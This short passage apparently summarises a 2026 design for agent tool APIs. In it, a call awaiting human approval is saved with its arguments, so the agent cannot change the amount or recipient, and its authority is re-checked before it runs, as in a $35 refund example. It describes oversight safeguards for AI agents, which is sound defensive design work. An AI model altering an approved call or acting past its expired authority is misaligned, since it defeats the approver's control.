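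*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which an agent continues with other work while a call waits for approval. The system saves the proposed call with all its arguments and runs that saved call after approval, so the agent can't change the amount or the recipient in the meantime. The engine should check the call again just before it runs, because the agent's authority may have expired during the wait. For example, a manager might approve the sub-agent's $35 refund at 14:12, when the sub-agent's authority expired at 14:10.
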